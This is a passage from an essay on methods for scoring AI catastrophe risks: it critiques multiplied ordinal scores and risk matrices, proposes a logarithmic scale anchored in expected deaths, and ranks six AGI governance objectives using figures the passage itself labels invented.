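Engineers use a different method, called failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a product could fail and score each from 1 to 10 for how severe the failure would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect in time. They then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000.

Suppose complete brake failure in a car scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection, while a fault in the air conditioning scores 5, 5 and 4. Multiplying the three scores gives 100 in both cases, so the faults look equally urgent, even though the brake failure could kill the driver and the air conditioning fault would make her uncomfortable.

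The method's flaw is that it multiplies ordinal scores. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, finds the same mistake in guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, where some risks appear exactly twice as large as others only because someone multiplied their ranks. If each point stood for a factor of ten, the engineers should add the scores instead, as 80,000 Hours does when it compares global problems. The brakes would then get 17 and the air conditioning 14, a thousandfold difference that multiplying the scores hides completely.

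In 2019, American and German car industry bodies replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that gives the most weight to severity. The method still improves on a single score because it makes engineers consider frequency and detection separately. A committee scoring AI risks could rate severity, frequency and detection without multiplying the ratings together.

### Risk matrices and their critics

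Many organisations use an even simpler tool, a risk matrix, which is a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Its boxes are usually green, yellow or red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that these grids are now so common that people use them without question.

The risk analyst Tony Cox published the best-known critique of risk matrices in 2008. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, summarises Cox's main findings fairly. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If severe risks tend to be unlikely and likely risks tend to be mild, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

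For example, suppose a company's possible losses range from zero to $100 million. Its matrix counts probabilities over 50% and losses over $50 million as high. A risk with one high rating is "medium", and a risk with none is "low". A 60% chance of losing $15 million is medium, although the expected loss is only $9 million. A 40% chance of losing $35 million is low, although the expected loss is $14 million. In both cases, the percentage and the loss in millions add up to 75. If that were true of every risk the company faced, every medium risk would have a smaller expected loss than every low one. A manager who used the matrix to choose the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, calls the matrix's information "worse than useless" in such a case.

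AI risks could easily follow this pattern, since fraud is common and human extinction has never happened.

The people who assign the scores add their own errors. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, so the scale effectively had little more than two points. It also cites research in which people understood verbal descriptions of risk very differently, even after receiving guidance on what the words meant. An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review of 30 oil-industry papers that recommended risk matrices as best practice. The article lists a similar "centering bias" among the known flaws of these matrices.

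Defenders of matrices reply that people often have to decide before they have good data. Julian Talbot finds that matrices can quickly produce useful results in a well-run workshop. In a separate response to Cox, Talbot points out that Cox's article has only one table of consequences, which is a poor example, and no proper table for likelihood. Better definitions would reduce misunderstandings. But if "catastrophic" covers everything from a million deaths to eight billion, two risks in the same box can still differ 8,000-fold.

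Rough scores are useful for deciding which of 24 risks deserve a closer look, because a risk that kills thousands should stand out from one that causes inconvenience. They are much less useful for dividing a budget, because two risks might both score 9 even if another $10 million would halve one and leave the other unchanged.

### A scale anchored in deaths

A scale for AI disasters can avoid some of these problems if its numbers stand for definite quantities. One possibility is:

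score = 10 + log10(expected deaths ÷ 8 billion)

Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, and about eight billion people are alive. Because the scale is logarithmic, each point represents a tenfold change in expected deaths. Certain extinction scores 10, a 10% chance of extinction scores 9, and a 1% chance scores 8. A 1% chance of a million deaths is 10,000 expected deaths, which scores about 4. At the bottom of the scale, one expected death scores about 0.1.

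For comparison, road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, which scores 6.2 over one year and 7.7 over 30. The risk of a 10-kilometre asteroid impact scores about 3.5 over 30 years, even assuming the impact would kill everyone.

Equal differences between scores now have the same meaning all the way up the scale. A risk that scores 9 is a thousand times larger than one that scores 6, and a 6 is a thousand times larger than a 3. But averaging scores is still misleading. If one risk scores 10 and another scores 4, the average score is 7, which stands for eight million expected deaths. The actual figures are eight billion and 8,000, which average about four billion, or about 500 times as many. Averaging the expected deaths first and then converting the result to a score gives the correct answer, 9.7.

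The same mistake can happen when two experts disagree about a single risk. Suppose one thinks extinction is certain and the other's estimate comes to only 8,000 expected deaths. A government that trusts both equally should act on a roughly 50% chance of extinction. Reporting their average score as 7 would hide this. The average severities in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues have a similar weakness, because each level of financial loss on the study's scale is about 100 times larger than the one below.

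### What a count of deaths leaves out

A permanent world dictatorship that killed nobody would have no score, since the logarithm of zero deaths is undefined. Most definitions of catastrophe cover more than deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes severe disruption of the global social and political order, as well as several million deaths. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes a definition of existential risk that, like the one behind maxipok, doesn't require anyone to die.

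Turchin and Denkenberger build their scale around extinction partly because nobody knows how to measure lost potential. That makes the scale clearer, but tyranny still matters even though it is hard to measure. One could instead ask people how many deaths would be as bad as a given loss of freedom. Stevens thought loudness could be measured in a similar way, because listeners can judge how many times louder one tone is than another. People will disagree much more about tyranny. If a lasting world dictatorship were certain, someone who considers it as bad as 100 million deaths, the figure that Saeri and colleagues suggest for authoritarian lock-in, would give it 8.1, and someone who considers it as bad as the death of half of humanity would give it 9.7.

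The count also gives a child's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's. It leaves out poverty, injuries, animals, any AI systems that can suffer, and people who have not been born. If it included 100 billion possible future people, extinction would mean 108 billion lives lost and score 11.1, above the scale's intended maximum of 10.

Including future people can change how disasters compare. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that any global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction. For a war that killed 800 million people, this would add about 72 million expected deaths among the living, which hardly affects the score. But it would also add an expected loss of a billion future lives, more than the number of people killed in the war.

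### The six objectives under two sets of assumptions

The anchored scale can also score objectives by the number of expected deaths that meeting them would avert. The figures in the following illustration are invented, except for the number of people alive. The illustration covers 30 years and assumes that meeting an objective would eliminate the risk listed beside it. It counts tyranny and lock-in as an equivalent number of deaths. To avoid counting the same lives twice, it credits safe development only with preventing misuse and accidents.

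Each cell with two percentages gives a high-risk assumption first and a low-risk one second. Published estimates also differ widely. The experts in the Delphi study gave many AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with figures of 0.01% to 0.35%. The gap is partly due to the tournaments counting only disasters that killed at least 800 million people, a threshold far above the Delphi study's.

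| Objective | Harm that it would prevent | Chance of the harm | Share of value lost by waiting five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss of control | Everyone dies | 10% / 0.05% | 50% / 10% |
| Keeping development safe | Misuse or an accident kills 80 million | 20% / 2% | 40% / 20% |
| Avoiding concentration of power | A lasting dictatorship over much of the world, as bad as 800 million deaths | 10% / 2% | 40% / 25% |
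| Keeping the peace | A war kills 800 million | 5% / 1% | 30% / 20% |
| Sharing benefits | 80 million die for lack of treatments that richer people have | 40% / 40% | 10% / 10% |
| Keeping the future open | A harmful arrangement becomes permanent, as bad as 80 million deaths | 10% / 1% | 30% / 20% |

Under the high-risk assumptions, a 5% chance of a war that kills 800 million people is 40 million expected deaths, so keeping the peace scores 7.7 for importance. Waiting five years would forfeit 30% of that, or 12 million lives, so it scores 7.2 for urgency. The same calculation gives all the other scores, with ranks in brackets:

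| Objective | Importance, high risk | Importance, low risk | Urgency, high risk | Urgency, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss of control | 9.0 (1) | 6.7 (4) | 8.7 (1) | 5.7 (4) |
| Keeping development safe | 7.3 (5) | 6.3 (5) | 6.9 (4) | 5.6 (5) |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 8.0 (2) | 7.3 (2) | 7.6 (2) | 6.7 (1) |
| Keeping the peace | 7.7 (3) | 7.0 (3) | 7.2 (3) | 6.3 (3) |
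| Sharing benefits | 7.6 (4) | 7.6 (1) | 6.6 (5) | 6.6 (2) |
| Keeping the future open | 7.0 (6) | 6.0 (6) | 6.5 (6) | 5.3 (6) |

Four objectives stay in the same relative order in every column: avoiding concentration of power, keeping the peace, keeping development safe, and keeping the future open. The other two move a long way. Preventing loss of control drops from first to fourth when its probability falls. Sharing benefits rises to first in importance because access to medicine can be unequal without anything going dramatically wrong.

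Even a small chance of extinction puts preventing loss of control back in first place. With the other high-risk figures unchanged, it ranks first if that chance is above 1%. With the low-risk figures, the threshold is only 0.4%. Someone who is unsure whether the chance is 0.1% or 5% therefore can't say which objective matters most.

The stable ranks are less reliable than they look, because both sets of assumptions use the same estimates of how bad each disaster would be. If a dictatorship were as bad as 100 million deaths instead of 800 million, avoiding concentration of power would lose 0.9 points in every column. It would fall from second to fifth in importance under the high-risk assumptions and to fourth under the low-risk ones. Keeping the future open comes last mainly because the scores leave out future generations, who are the main reason to care about it. If safe development also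 got credit for half of the reduction in loss of control, its importance under the high-risk assumptions would rise from 7.3 to 8.7.

A gap of 0.1 between scores means nothing here, because it represents a difference of about 25% between guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Could governance itself score close to 10?

On the anchored scale, an actual 10 would require everyone to be certain to die without AGI governance and certain to live with it. Even a 9 requires governance to avert 800 million expected deaths. Someone who gives AGI governance a score near 10 for both importance and urgency has to defend four premises:

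1. AGI puts an enormous number of lives, or something equally valuable, at risk.
2. Governance can remove a large part of that risk.
3. Much of the opportunity will be lost if governments wait.
4. Nothing else would do the same job.

The best objection to the claim about stakes is that its probabilities have very little support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and that estimates depend on scenarios that have never occurred. The top of the range from the forecasting tournaments, a 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths, scores only 6.5, though it covers just the years to 2030. But the lack of a standard method is equally a reason to distrust very low estimates, so it supports a wide range of scores more than a low score. Governments also don't need to accept a score of 9 before they act.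 Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

Critics of the second premise doubt that anyone could enforce the rules. Some participants in the Millennium Project's survey pointed out that the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or enforce pledges on greenhouse gases. One thought compulsory registration would drive developers into secrecy, and another thought no rule would work as long as people could own computing equipment privately. But partial success can be valuable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. On a logarithmic scale, governance that removed only a tenth of the risk would score just one point less than governance that removed it all. A stronger objection is that bad governance could add to the risk,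 for example by giving one government control of the only AGI project. The expected number of lives saved might then be negative, which the scale can't represent.

The third premise affects only urgency. Saeri and colleagues write that the window for avoiding catastrophe "remains open but is narrowing", though their survey didn't measure how quickly. One of the Millennium Project's respondents objected that nobody can regulate AI effectively until they understand how it works. Another preferred to start with very restrictive rules and relax them later. Starting with strict rules is better if dangerous AI systems would be harder to undo than laws, but worse if the laws create officials and companies that profit from keeping them. If waiting five years forfeits 10% of the value instead of 50%, the urgency score falls by 0.7.

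Whether anything could replace governance depends on what the word covers. One respondent trusted private competition more than public regulation and asked who would regulate the regulators. Companies do have a commercial reason to make AI that obeys its users, so if that turns out to be easy, they may prevent most losses of control without any help. But companies in a race will probably still do too little about the largest risks, which fall mainly on other people. If governance includes norms and companies' own rules, then voluntary safety work counts as governance, and the claim that nothing could replace it is almost true by definition. But a high score for governance in that sense doesn't support any particular law. Someone who wants a licensing system or a treaty has to show what it would add to what companies would do anyway.

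The invented figures above for the six objectives add up to about 976 million expected deaths under the high-risk assumptions and 62 million under the low-risk ones, ignoring that the same person can't die in two disasters. Suppose governance could prevent half of these deaths, but other efforts would have prevented half of those anyway. Under these premises, governance would save 244 million lives in the first case, for a score of 8.5, and about 16 million in the second, for a score of 7.3. Preventing every road death in the world for 30 years would save about 36 million lives, so AGI governance would save nearly seven times as many in the first case and a little under half as many in the second.
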